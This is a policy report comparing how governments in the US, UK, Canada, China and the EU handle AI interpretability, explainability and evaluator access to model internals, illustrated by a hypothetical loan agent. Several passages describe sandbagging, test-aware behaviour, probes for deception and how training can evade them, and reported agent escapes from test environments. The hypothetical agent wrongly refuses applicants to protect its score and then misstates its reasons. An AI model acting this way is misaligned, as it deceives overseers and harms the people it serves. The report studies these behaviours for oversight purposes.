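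But independent researchers need access to the models. According to Marge's slides, the AI companies contribute computing power and "frontier model credits". Credits normally provide only black-box access, which would be enough for investigating long failures but not for tracing circuits. DARPA promises universities access to frontier-scale models but doesn't specify whether this includes their internals. GovSignals tells applicants that the first cycle relies on cloud services and asks them to estimate the computing or model credits they need.

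Unless a company agrees to provide more access, a team working on causal mechanisms will probably have to study an open-weight model. The team could develop a method this way, but it would not show that the method works on the strongest closed models, which the Action Plan describes as poorly understood. The White House has not made open weights an explicit priority since the Action Plan, and the August strategy doesn't mention them, according to The Next Web. The same article cites Michael Schiffer of the Center for American Progress, who wrote that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. American researchers may therefore do some of this national security work on Chinese models.

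### The March 2026 legislative framework

AI Forge could produce methods for inspecting a model, but only a law or a contract would oblige a company to allow the inspection. In March 2026, the administration sent Congress its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of legislative requests. The Wilson Center's summary of these requests covers protecting children, dealing with the local effects of data centres, preventing censorship, expanding regulatory sandboxes and AI-ready data, and strengthening the workforce. It lists no duty to explain outputs, disclose how a model works or give outsiders access to its internals.

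The framework also asks for a national AI standard that would override some state laws. States would keep specified powers over matters such as child protection, zoning, procurement and public services. The Wilson Center's examples of these powers do not include transparency, so a state law requiring developers to disclose information about their models might be overridden. That would depend on the statute Congress wrote, which could include its own transparency duty.

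## Have other governments made the same move?

Britain made the same move two months before the White House published its AI Action Plan. In May 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute announced plans to look for signs of deception in models' internals. The institute now leads a fund that has awarded over £27 million for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and interpretability is one of the fund's priorities. Canada has paid for a few related projects, but its government presents its national strategy in terms of trust and transparency. Chinese guidance treated poor interpretability as a risk in 2024, although Chinese normally uses one word for both interpretability and explainability. None of these plans and programmes requires developers to let anyone inspect their models.

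### Britain's institute went further than its national plan

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025) does not use the words "explainability" or "interpretability". Matt Clifford wrote it at the technology secretary's request, and its 50 recommendations mostly concern data centres, skills and the use of AI in public services.

Two of Clifford's recommendations come fairly close. He wanted the government to keep funding the institute's research, including "foundational safety", and to build tools that check whether AI systems "perform as claimed and work as intended". A bank could test its loan agent with such a tool without seeing the model's weights, by giving the agent old applications and comparing its decisions with what the borrowers later did. Clifford's case for these tools was largely economic, since he expected people to adopt AI faster if they trusted it.

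Britain's change came from its AI institute, so comparing only the British and American national plans would miss it. According to the trade association techUK (2025), the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and released its research agenda on 6 May.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* has no section on interpretability. It treats interpretability as a tool for other work:

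- The team studying autonomous systems is investigating probes, the small classifiers that read a model's activations, as a way to detect deception.
- The control team may use probes and activation steering to supervise models that work inside AI companies, where they could reach sensitive code.
- The alignment team wants help in finding the situations that would make a model behave maliciously. It chose this problem partly because researchers could solve it without decoding the whole network.

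The agenda also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. For example, the institute tests whether a model could copy itself across the internet, and plans separate tests of whether models tend to preserve themselves or subvert the controls on them.

### The trouble with rare misbehaviour

The institute is particularly worried about sandbagging, in which a model hides a dangerous ability or tendency from its testers. A model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose. It might behave well until it sees evidence that the date is after any pre-release testing. Or it might misbehave so rarely that the testers never see it.

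Some arithmetic shows why the last of these is hard to deal with from outside. Suppose our loan agent wrongly refuses one applicant in every 10,000 to protect its performance score. If the bank tests it on 1,000 applications, the chance of seeing no such refusal is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The bank would need about 30,000 test applications for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and its staff would still have to recognise that refusal as different from the others. If the agent handled a million applications a year, it would wrongly refuse about 100 people.

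A probe could help because the bank can run it on every application after launch, at little extra cost. If it worked, it would flag the suspicious refusals as they happened. The institute thinks probes may be cheaper or more effective than methods that use only a model's text. It plans to test this by comparing the two, and expects each to have advantages in different situations.

### A definition that refers to internals

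In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that this was a week after the White House called for similar funding. The fund covers alignment, control and interpretability, a list that overlaps heavily with the Action Plan's. The institute's own agenda was already public, so the timing alone doesn't show that Britain was following America.

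The AI Security Institute's *Interpretability*, which sets out the research the institute hoped to fund, is more exact than the American documents. It describes interpretability as something that "provides access to AI systems' internal mechanisms". A clear letter to a refused applicant could arguably satisfy DARPA's definition, but it would not satisfy this one.

The first topic on the list is lie detection. Researchers can train a probe on a model's honest and dishonest statements, but it is hard to know what the probe has learned to detect. It might respond to an intention to deceive, to false statements in general, or to the model's estimate of what the user believes.

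Suppose the agent refuses our applicant to protect its score and then writes that she has high debts. She does have high debts, so a probe that detects falsehoods would find nothing wrong. Only a probe that detects the intention to mislead would help her, and the institute asks whether researchers can separate that intention from truthfulness at all.

Several of the institute's other questions are just as basic:

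- Does every kind of deception depend on some common mechanism inside the model? If so, a detector aimed at that mechanism would be hard to evade.
- Does a detector stop working once developers train a model against it? The model could learn to deceive in ways the probe misses, and this could happen by accident if the probe's verdicts leaked into the training data.
- Do detectors built on weak models still work on stronger ones?

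One suggestion that would suit the loan agent well is for investigators to ask it directly whether its performance score affected this refusal, and to monitor its activations while it answers. The question focuses attention on one specific claim, and the activations might reveal a false answer even if it was convincing. The institute listed this combination as new and knew of no earlier work on it.

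### What the funder thinks of present methods

The institute warns that current techniques may fail on future models, and that no method of intervening on a model's internals has yet proved to be "a reliable, central technique". The institute has some reason to stress unsolved problems, since they justify its grants, but the examples it gives are specific.

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, and the units they find can fail to respond when they should. A unit that usually responds to missed payments might stay inactive for some applicants who have missed one, because training penalizes the use of many units. An auditor who relied on that unit would overlook those applicants.

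More capable models may also use concepts that people do not have. The institute proposes trying the tools on chess programs that play better than any human, where researchers would have to interpret ideas no player has thought of. Researchers usually work out what a unit represents by checking which words activate it, but if future models reason internally instead of in text, there may be no words to check.

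Interventions could be useful sooner, especially for tests that models recognise as tests. Researchers have already changed a model's internal representation of being tested, and the institute wants to know whether altering a model's beliefs this way could reveal tendencies that ordinary tests miss. It also suggests leaving the model unchanged and rewording the test until the model's representation of "this is a test" is as weak as possible. A bank could use this second method to make its test applications look like ordinary work.

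### Sixty grants, partly paid for by AI companies

Britain has also funded research. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The grants average roughly £450,000 and, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, range from £50,000 to £1 million. The top British grant is comparable to the first-cycle cap in America's AI Forge.

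It is hard to tell how much of the £27 million pays for work on model internals, because the announcement doesn't break down the funding by subject. None of the three projects it describes in detail is mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense.

The closest is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero wants to build a system whose reasoning is easy to inspect from the start. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. This could avoid having to decode activations, but only if the language faithfully reflects what the components compute. Even if the design succeeds, it will not help anyone inspect models already built in the usual way.

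In another of the three projects, the physicist Eva Silverstein and the neuroscientist Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. In the third, economists led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and the design of an AI system's memory could keep the system under control. Neither project requires identifying what a trained model represents.

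A better candidate is in Germany. In February 2026, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) announced a two-year grant for five researchers to study how models detect that they are being tested. One of the project's leaders, Sahar Abdelnabi, is the lead author of the earlier work on changing a model's representation of a test, so the new project may well involve studying the models' internals.

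Some of the money comes from companies whose models researchers might want to inspect. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. This doesn't make the results unreliable, but it weakens the argument that government funding makes the research independent of the companies.

Access is a problem here too, because the fund offers researchers cloud computing and the same kind of model credits as AI Forge. The AI Security Institute itself has better access. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Model Transparency* mentions access to reasoning traces from several AI companies. It also lists using probes and sparse autoencoders to find misalignment that behavioural tests miss. But reasoning traces are text, and the advertisement does not say that companies have shared their weights. Some of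 the experiments it describes use open-weight models.

The funding may not last. When the institute announced the 60 awards, it promised another round that summer. It now says on the project's website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Its existing alternatives are smaller or have different aims. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists a Challenge Fund that pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on AI security, and 20 projects on how society can withstand AI-related failures.

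### Canada pays for neighbouring research

Canada supported the Alignment Project from the beginning, through its AI Safety Institute and the research organisation CIFAR. (The Canadian institute is separate from the American centre CAISI, which has the same initials.) Australia's AI Safety Institute joined later. Both governments therefore back a fund that covers work on model internals, whatever is in their national plans.

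The Canadian institute also has a C$27 million research programme at CIFAR. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme would focus at first on known and emerging risks rather than on the longer-term danger of an AI system far more intelligent than people. This remit is broad, and the programme has funded a correspondingly wide range of projects.

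The first ten grants came in June 2025, a month before the American plan, and each provided C$100,000 for one year. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists four of them under the heading "Trustworthy & interpretable Large Language Models". Three of the four have little to do with interpretability. One project aims to stop image generators from producing explicit content or revealing private data, another uses debate to improve how AI agents reason about norms, and a third automates the search for ways to attack language models.

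The fourth is Bengio's project on "latent explanations". He plans to train an AI system to generate possible hidden reasons behind a model's decisions and estimate how accurate they are. His long-term aim is a guardrail that monitors AI agents. At our bank, such a guardrail might generate two possible reasons for a refusal, that the applicant could not afford the loan or that the agent was protecting its score, and estimate how likely each was. That is close to what we most need to know about the agent. The project isn't necessarily mechanistic interpretability, because someone could generate and weigh such reasons using only the agent's outputs.

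In February 2026 Canada committed C$1 million to the Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Four Canadian projects each received C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. The directors of the CIFAR programme said the work would help make AI "safe, trustworthy and interpretable", but none of the four projects has interpretability as its stated subject.

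Two of them could still be useful to people who study model internals. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is adapting statistical methods for rare events to language models, which addresses the same problem as our one wrongful refusal in 10,000, but from outside the model. Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto is generating artificial physics data in which the underlying quantities are known, to find out whether models trained on it learn those quantities. Interpretability researchers need such examples because they can rarely check their account of what a model has learned against a known answer.

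A later round of CIFAR grants funded research on the social side of AI safety, including a project on reliable information and public understanding of AI. Canada has supported plenty of safety research since 2025, but its grants do not show a shift towards studying model internals like the one at the British institute.

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the national strategy last, on 4 June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) lists "increasing AI transparency" among its main outcomes, alongside protecting children and personal information. The government also promises strong national capabilities in AI safety.

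The Canadian government concludes that people will not use AI until they trust it. It cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems, and only 12% of Canadian businesses were using AI to produce goods or services. Transparency meant to build that trust could involve telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, or why it refused them a loan. A map of the circuits in a language model would do little to help most people trust it.

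### One Chinese word for both ideas

China's main official guidance on AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards, dates the first version to 9 September 2024. Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a consultancy's summary, lists "poor interpretability" among the risks that the committee considers intrinsic to AI, along with bias, weak robustness and vulnerability to attack.

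China may have made interpretability a national concern ten months before the United States, but the English word "interpretability" is the consultancy's and does not show what the drafters meant. The usual Chinese term, 可解释性 (*kějiěshìxìng*), literally means something like "capable of being explained", and translators use either "explainability" or "interpretability" for it.

The English title of a Chinese paper can be misleading. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in the journal article *Interpretability Risks of AI Models in Digital Finance Scenarios*, use 可解释性 in the Chinese title and "interpretability" in the English one. They discuss the use of AI in finance for tasks such as assessing risk and detecting fraud, and much of what they cover would be called explainability in this report. They trace interpretability risks to complex algorithms, hidden bias in the data, and a mismatch between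 what developers optimise for and what regulators want explained. They add that an explanation can stop being valid when the model changes. If our bank updated its agent in June, for example, the bank's explanations from May might no longer be true.

Their remedies include better model engineering, data management, outside audits, common standards and clear rules about who is responsible. An auditor might examine a model's internals, but a bank could adopt most of these remedies without mechanistic interpretability.

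China's TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, two months after the American plan. The framework would have been an obvious place for China to make the same move. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the most significant changes as a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them, within the same overall structure.

The new version does give more attention to frontier risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern about people losing control of AI and about the abuse of open-source models. The British institute's interest in internals grew out of a similar fear of losing control. However, a government with that fear could also limit what AI agents may do or require a person to approve their actions, and neither measure depends on understanding the model.

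The framework offers guidance and does not fund research. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), published by China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, calls it a guideline and reports that the government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies. It can influence later standards, but it does not itself require developers to explain or inspect anything.

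### New research or new vocabulary?

| Country | Document or programme | Term | What it refers to | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Interpretability | "Inner workings" and the reasons for outputs | AI Forge, with no awards listed so far |
| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Neither term | Not applicable | Policy recommendations |
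| United Kingdom | Research agenda, May 2025 | Interpretability, white-box methods | Internals | The institute's own research |
| United Kingdom | Alignment Project, July 2025 | Interpretability | Internal mechanisms | Grants of £50,000 to £1 million |
| Canada | Catalyst Grants, June 2025 | "Interpretable" | Mostly the safety of language models in general | C$100,000 per project |
| Canada | National strategy, June 2026 | "AI transparency" | Left open in the list of outcomes | Policy commitments |
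| China | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | "Poor interpretability", in an English summary | A risk of AI systems | Guidance |

Britain and the United States have both added research on the internals of AI models to older duties to explain decisions. American lenders still have to give reasons for refusing a loan, and Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. Neither government has connected the research to these duties. If a British grantee discovered how to detect a deceptive explanation, the grantee would not have to help a refused borrower, and the bank would not have to use the method.

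Canada's shift looks more like a change of vocabulary than a move to mechanistic interpretability. "Interpretable" is a general term of approval there for safe language models, and only one of the first ten grants, Bengio's, clearly tries to find the reasons behind a model's decisions. In China, even a change of vocabulary would be hard to detect, because drafters could use the same word for explaining decisions and for inspecting a model's internals. A Chinese standard or grant that called for access to weights or activations would be a better sign of a shift.

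Research in one country could still affect what businesses in another have to explain. South Korea, for instance, requires businesses to explain high-impact AI only as far as is technically feasible. If a British-funded project made it practical to trace why a language model had refused a loan, a Korean bank might find it harder to argue that it could not explain the refusal.

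## Does any frontier AI rule require developers to inspect internals?

None of the main frontier AI rules in the EU or the United States expressly requires developers to examine their models' weights or activations. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and the accompanying Code of Practice mentions activations once, in a passage on what evaluators should be able to see. The European Commission can also demand a model's weights and examine the model itself, though it is not known to have used this power. The American rules mostly concern what developers publish about their safety practices.

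### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The AI Act's explanation duties protect people affected by a system's decisions. Article 55 instead covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure (CSET, 2025). The evaluations must reflect "the state of the art" and include adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Article 55 does not mention interpretability or activations.

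These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers can use a voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta announced that it would not sign. A developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance another way.

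CSET describes signing as bringing a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory had followed the Code but still broken the law.

### What signatories must do, and what is only an example

The Code's Safety and Security chapter never uses the word "interpretability". It lists a "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among possible sources of risk. Signatories use this list to identify risks, but they do not have to make their models explainable.

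| Subject | What signatories must do | What the chapter gives as examples or leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Use at least state-of-the-art methods to assess what the model can do and tends to do | Benchmarks, simulations, adversarial testing and others, none of them defined by access to internals |
| Deception during tests | Use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise it | More computing time, better tools, fine-tuning, prompt engineering |
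| Evaluators' access | Provide "adequate" access | Activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, "as appropriate" |
| Checks after release | Give outside evaluators the strongest version, one with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought | Monitoring of chains of thought that users cannot see |
| Safety measures | Make them appropriate and robust | Removing training data that could lead to unfaithful reasoning; making written reasoning more transparent |

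Only the entry on evaluators' access mentions model internals. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. Gradients measure how much a result would change if each number inside the model changed slightly.

How binding this entry is depends on two definitions in the glossary of Samwald and colleagues' chapter. "Including" introduces the minimum that a term requires, which on its own would make access to activations compulsory. But the chapter qualifies the list with "as appropriate", which means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. So a signatory has to provide activations when an evaluation needs them, and the signatory makes the first judgement about whether it does.

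Even then, the duty is only to provide access, and the evaluators do not have to use it. A developer's own team could have access to every activation and still run only benchmarks.

The chapter covers written reasoning in more detail. It suggests that developers could show an evaluation is sound by using reasoning traces that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings'" and that evaluators can read. The White House used the phrase "inner workings" in its Action Plan the same month, but in the chapter it refers to text. The hint experiments showed that a model can omit from that text something that influenced its answer. The chapter partly allows for this by listing unfaithful reasoning as an undesirable tendency that developers might try to prevent. It also suggests that developers tell the Commission's AI Office if a model's chain of thought has become harder for people to read.

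### Was interpretability too immature to name?

Critics of the Code's third draft, released in March 2025, objected that it left out interpretability. The reply was that the Code sets outcomes and lets developers choose their methods, and that interpretability was too immature to require.

The final text partly supports this reply. Its preamble states that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge", and it gives credit to developers who reach equal or better safety by other means. The methods were immature, and a requirement to use sparse autoencoders, for example, could have produced a lot of paperwork without improving safety much.

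But the Code also prescribes some methods, not just outcomes, where its drafters had confidence in them. For security, it specifies multi-factor authentication and encryption of at least 256 bits, and a signatory that departs from the listed measures must use alternatives that achieve the same objectives. For each relevant evaluation, signatories must send the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

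They could also have named interpretability without requiring it. The chapter's examples of evaluation methods include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. This method is also fairly new, and listing it doesn't oblige anyone to use it. The immaturity of interpretability was a good reason not to require it, but a weaker reason to omit it from the examples.

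Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued for access to internals in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, at about the time of the third draft. They compared black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope, and argued that it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. A model may behave differently in each deployment setting, and testers cannot try them all. Evaluators who examine the internals might find a harmful capability that no test triggered. Tlaie and Farrell wanted outside evaluators to have controlled access. The final Code allows for this but qualifies it with "as appropriate".

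### How "state of the art" could bring interpretability in

Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available. "State of the art" goes further and refers to the forefront of research. A method could therefore become state of the art before most companies adopt it.

The duty to minimise deception during tests shows how this could work. Suppose later studies found that suppressing a model's internal signs that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, reliably exposed misbehaviour in most frontier models, including misbehaviour that fine-tuning and prompt engineering had missed. A signatory that used only those older techniques would struggle to claim that they were "at least state-of-the-art". It would in effect have to examine internals, even though the Code's wording had not changed.

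Such an advance could also affect models already on sale. Signatories must update their report on a model if they have reason to think their case for its safety has been seriously undermined. One listed ground is a development that materially improves the state of the art in evaluation.

The first obstacle is that the preamble allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, so a developer could argue that a model is too weak to need the newer test. The second is that the developer decides first what the state of the art is, though it must keep a record of its reasons in case the AI Office asks for them. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the office is enforcing terms that developers still partly define by their own criteria. This is a particular problem for interpretability because much of the best-known work comes from the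 developers. A company could dismiss a rival's technique as unproven, and the AI Office would need considerable expertise to show that the company was wrong.

### From queries to gradients

The Code does not explain when evaluators need each kind of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill this gap. It distinguishes three levels of access, two of which include internals, either partially ("grey-box") or fully ("white-box"), and matches each level to a term in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

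| Level | What evaluators can do | Matching term in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Query the model and read its outputs, sometimes with its chain of thought or with safeguards removed | Best practice |
| Grey-box | Also see logits and some activations, and fine-tune the model on their own data | State of the art |
| White-box | Also change activations, use gradients, and fine-tune the model towards an objective of their choice | "More innovative" methods |

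The levels also differ in how much evaluators learn about things like training data and the developer's own test results. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access might be enough for a minor update. They suggest grey-box access for a significant jump in capabilities, and white-box access for a larger jump or when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

Logits show why even partial access helps. Suppose our loan agent has a 0.3% chance of refusing a particular applicant who clearly qualifies. An evaluator with black-box access could run the application 1,000 times and would expect about three refusals, but might easily see one or six. An evaluator with logits could calculate the probability of the word "refuse" from a single run. (This works best if the agent answers at once. If it reasons first, the probability depends on what it has written, and the evaluator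 still has to sample many chains of reasoning.)

With gradients, the evaluator can also calculate which small changes to an input or activation would make a refusal more likely, instead of guessing at prompts. Full white-box access would also allow causal tests like the one described earlier for the refused loan.

Researchers draw the lines between access levels in slightly different places. Tlaie and Farrell classify circuit-level interpretability as grey-box in their text but as white-box in the caption to their diagram. They also describe a "de facto white-box" level, at which evaluators can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

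That arrangement would address the companies' most serious objection, security. According to Charnock and colleagues, even the probabilities a model assigns to the next token can reveal details of its size and design, and someone with activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. They recommend that evaluators work on the company's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. Some of the more ambitious privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for large models.

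If Charnock and colleagues have matched the levels correctly, a state-of-the-art evaluation of a much more capable model would give outsiders at least some view of its activations. But the match is their interpretation and does not bind the AI Office. They also expect the standards to change over time.

### What outside evaluators actually get

Charnock and colleagues found that, in practice, outside evaluators are often limited to black-box access, sometimes with the model's chains of thought. They relied largely on public reports up to January 2026, so they may have missed private arrangements.

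Evaluators also get little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations, yet a year after its publication Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. Charnock and colleagues describe the 20 days as a requirement, but the words "for example" leave a developer some room to argue for fewer. Three days is still far short of 20. Such a short period would limit interpretability more than most methods, because evaluators have to build and check a probe for each new model but can run an existing benchmark in an afternoon.

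The information that independent evaluators receive can also be limited. OpenAI once told one of them, METR, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The statement was some help, but METR had no way to check it.

Signatories to the Code must have qualified outside evaluators test a model unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or they searched early and found no one suitable. They must also tell the AI Office what access those evaluators had. The office should therefore know whether anyone outside the company saw a model's activations, even if the public does not.

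### The Commission's power under Article 92

The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself instead of relying on evaluators chosen by the developer. Article 92 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows this to check compliance when the information requested from the developer is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official online version, confirms that the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

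The article does not mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, does. It allows the Commission to request:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure on which the model runs
- the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have

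Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and record all its activations. The power to modify the system's state presumably also covers changing those activations. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. European officials could therefore legally do all the kinds of mechanistic interpretability described so far, provided the access is appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

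However, this power allows the Commission to inspect a model's internals without requiring developers to have done so first. If a developer has never traced a circuit in its model, the Commission would have to do the tracing itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began.

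Outside experts could help, but the regulation requires the Commission to consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible check on independence, though it could make it harder to appoint the most experienced people, many of whom have tested frontier models under agreements with the developers.

A developer that obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

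### Many questions, but no known inspection

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic had not made a similar offer after four or five meetings about its Mythos model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

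Once the Commission could enforce the Act, it began by asking for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably better because his firm represents model developers. The requests covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the Commission was looking at how much access outside evaluators had received and whether developers had acted on their recommendations.

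Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, and the detailed requirement comes from the voluntary Code. If the Commission treats the Code as a guide to what the law requires of all developers, the passage on activations could matter even to those that never signed it.

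The Commission then sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments over the summer and attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been and whether they had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Of its known questions, this one comes closest to asking about model internals. But "monitoring" often means reading a model's actions and chain of thought, so the Commission may not have had internals in mind.

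On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. No Article 92 evaluation has become public, and the spokesperson's statement suggests neither company has faced one.

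Formal proceedings would not necessarily change this. They can end in a fine, but the Commission could bring them based on documents alone. The July regulation also allows it to evaluate a model without first opening proceedings. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such incidents, although the Commission could treat them as failures of risk assessment.

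Three organisations want the Commission to move faster, according to Uuk's summary of their open letter. One of them is Pour Demain, where Farrell worked when he argued for deeper access. The organisations urge the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want it to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves.

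Investigating the summer's incidents would be a natural occasion to inspect a model's internals. The Code already requires signatories to analyse the root cause of a serious incident, including the factors that contributed to the model's outputs. The factors it lists are the inputs and any safeguard failures. A developer could probably meet this requirement using logs, without finding out what inside the model led it to attack.

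### What must a developer publish if it relies on interpretability?

Suppose a developer decides to release a model partly because a probe found no sign of deception in 50,000 test conversations. In the EU, a signatory would have to give the AI Office the results, explain how it ran and scored the test, and supply the random samples. The public would get much less, because signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticises this limit for reducing outside scrutiny.

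California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 does not require interpretability or give evaluators a right to access activations. But if our developer's framework relied on the probe, the law would require the company to use it. The company could drop the probe later, but if the change was material, it would have to publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. It also could not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. It would not have to release the probe or the activations, and it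 could redact trade secrets, so readers might learn that the probe had found nothing without learning how often it misses deception.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it covers developers' published safety frameworks and incident reports, and it lets developers choose their evaluation methods. Neither law requires a company that never mentions interpretability to publish anything about it.

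At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October analysis by the legal publication Lawfare argued that the result is a licensing system in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Early access could mean anything from querying a model to having its weights. As of early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether government testers see any model's internals.

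## Do regulators distinguish a model's motivations from its decisions?

Officials distinguish a model's motivations from its decisions in some documents, but the distinction rarely affects what anyone has to inspect. The EU's Code of Practice lists ten "propensities" as possible sources of risk, and DARPA's AI Forge challenges refer to an agent's "learned goals". Explanation laws cover a system's decisions but not its wider tendencies. Even a developer that follows the Code can assess its model's propensities almost entirely from behaviour. Officials have connected goals with model internals mainly in research programmes, which place no obligations on developers.

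### Comparing the documents

An account of an AI system can describe one decision, a mechanism or a lasting disposition. For our loan agent, the decision is the refusal, the mechanism is the computation that produced it, and the disposition is any tendency to refuse people to protect the agent's performance score. The table also shows who receives the account, whether the evidence comes from stated reasons, behaviour or internals, and whether the document is guidance, funding or law. Canada's strategy and China's safety framework are too general on these points to classify.

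| Document | What the account is about | Who receives it | Where the evidence comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's four principles, 2021 | A decision, or how the system works in general | The intended audience | Left open; outside tests can be enough | Guidance |
| NIST's risk framework, 2023 | A decision, or how the system works in general | Users and others, according to their role | Left open | Guidance |
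| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | A decision | The person concerned | Left open, but the account must be true | Law |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | A decision | The applicant | Left open, but the reasons must be the real ones | Law |
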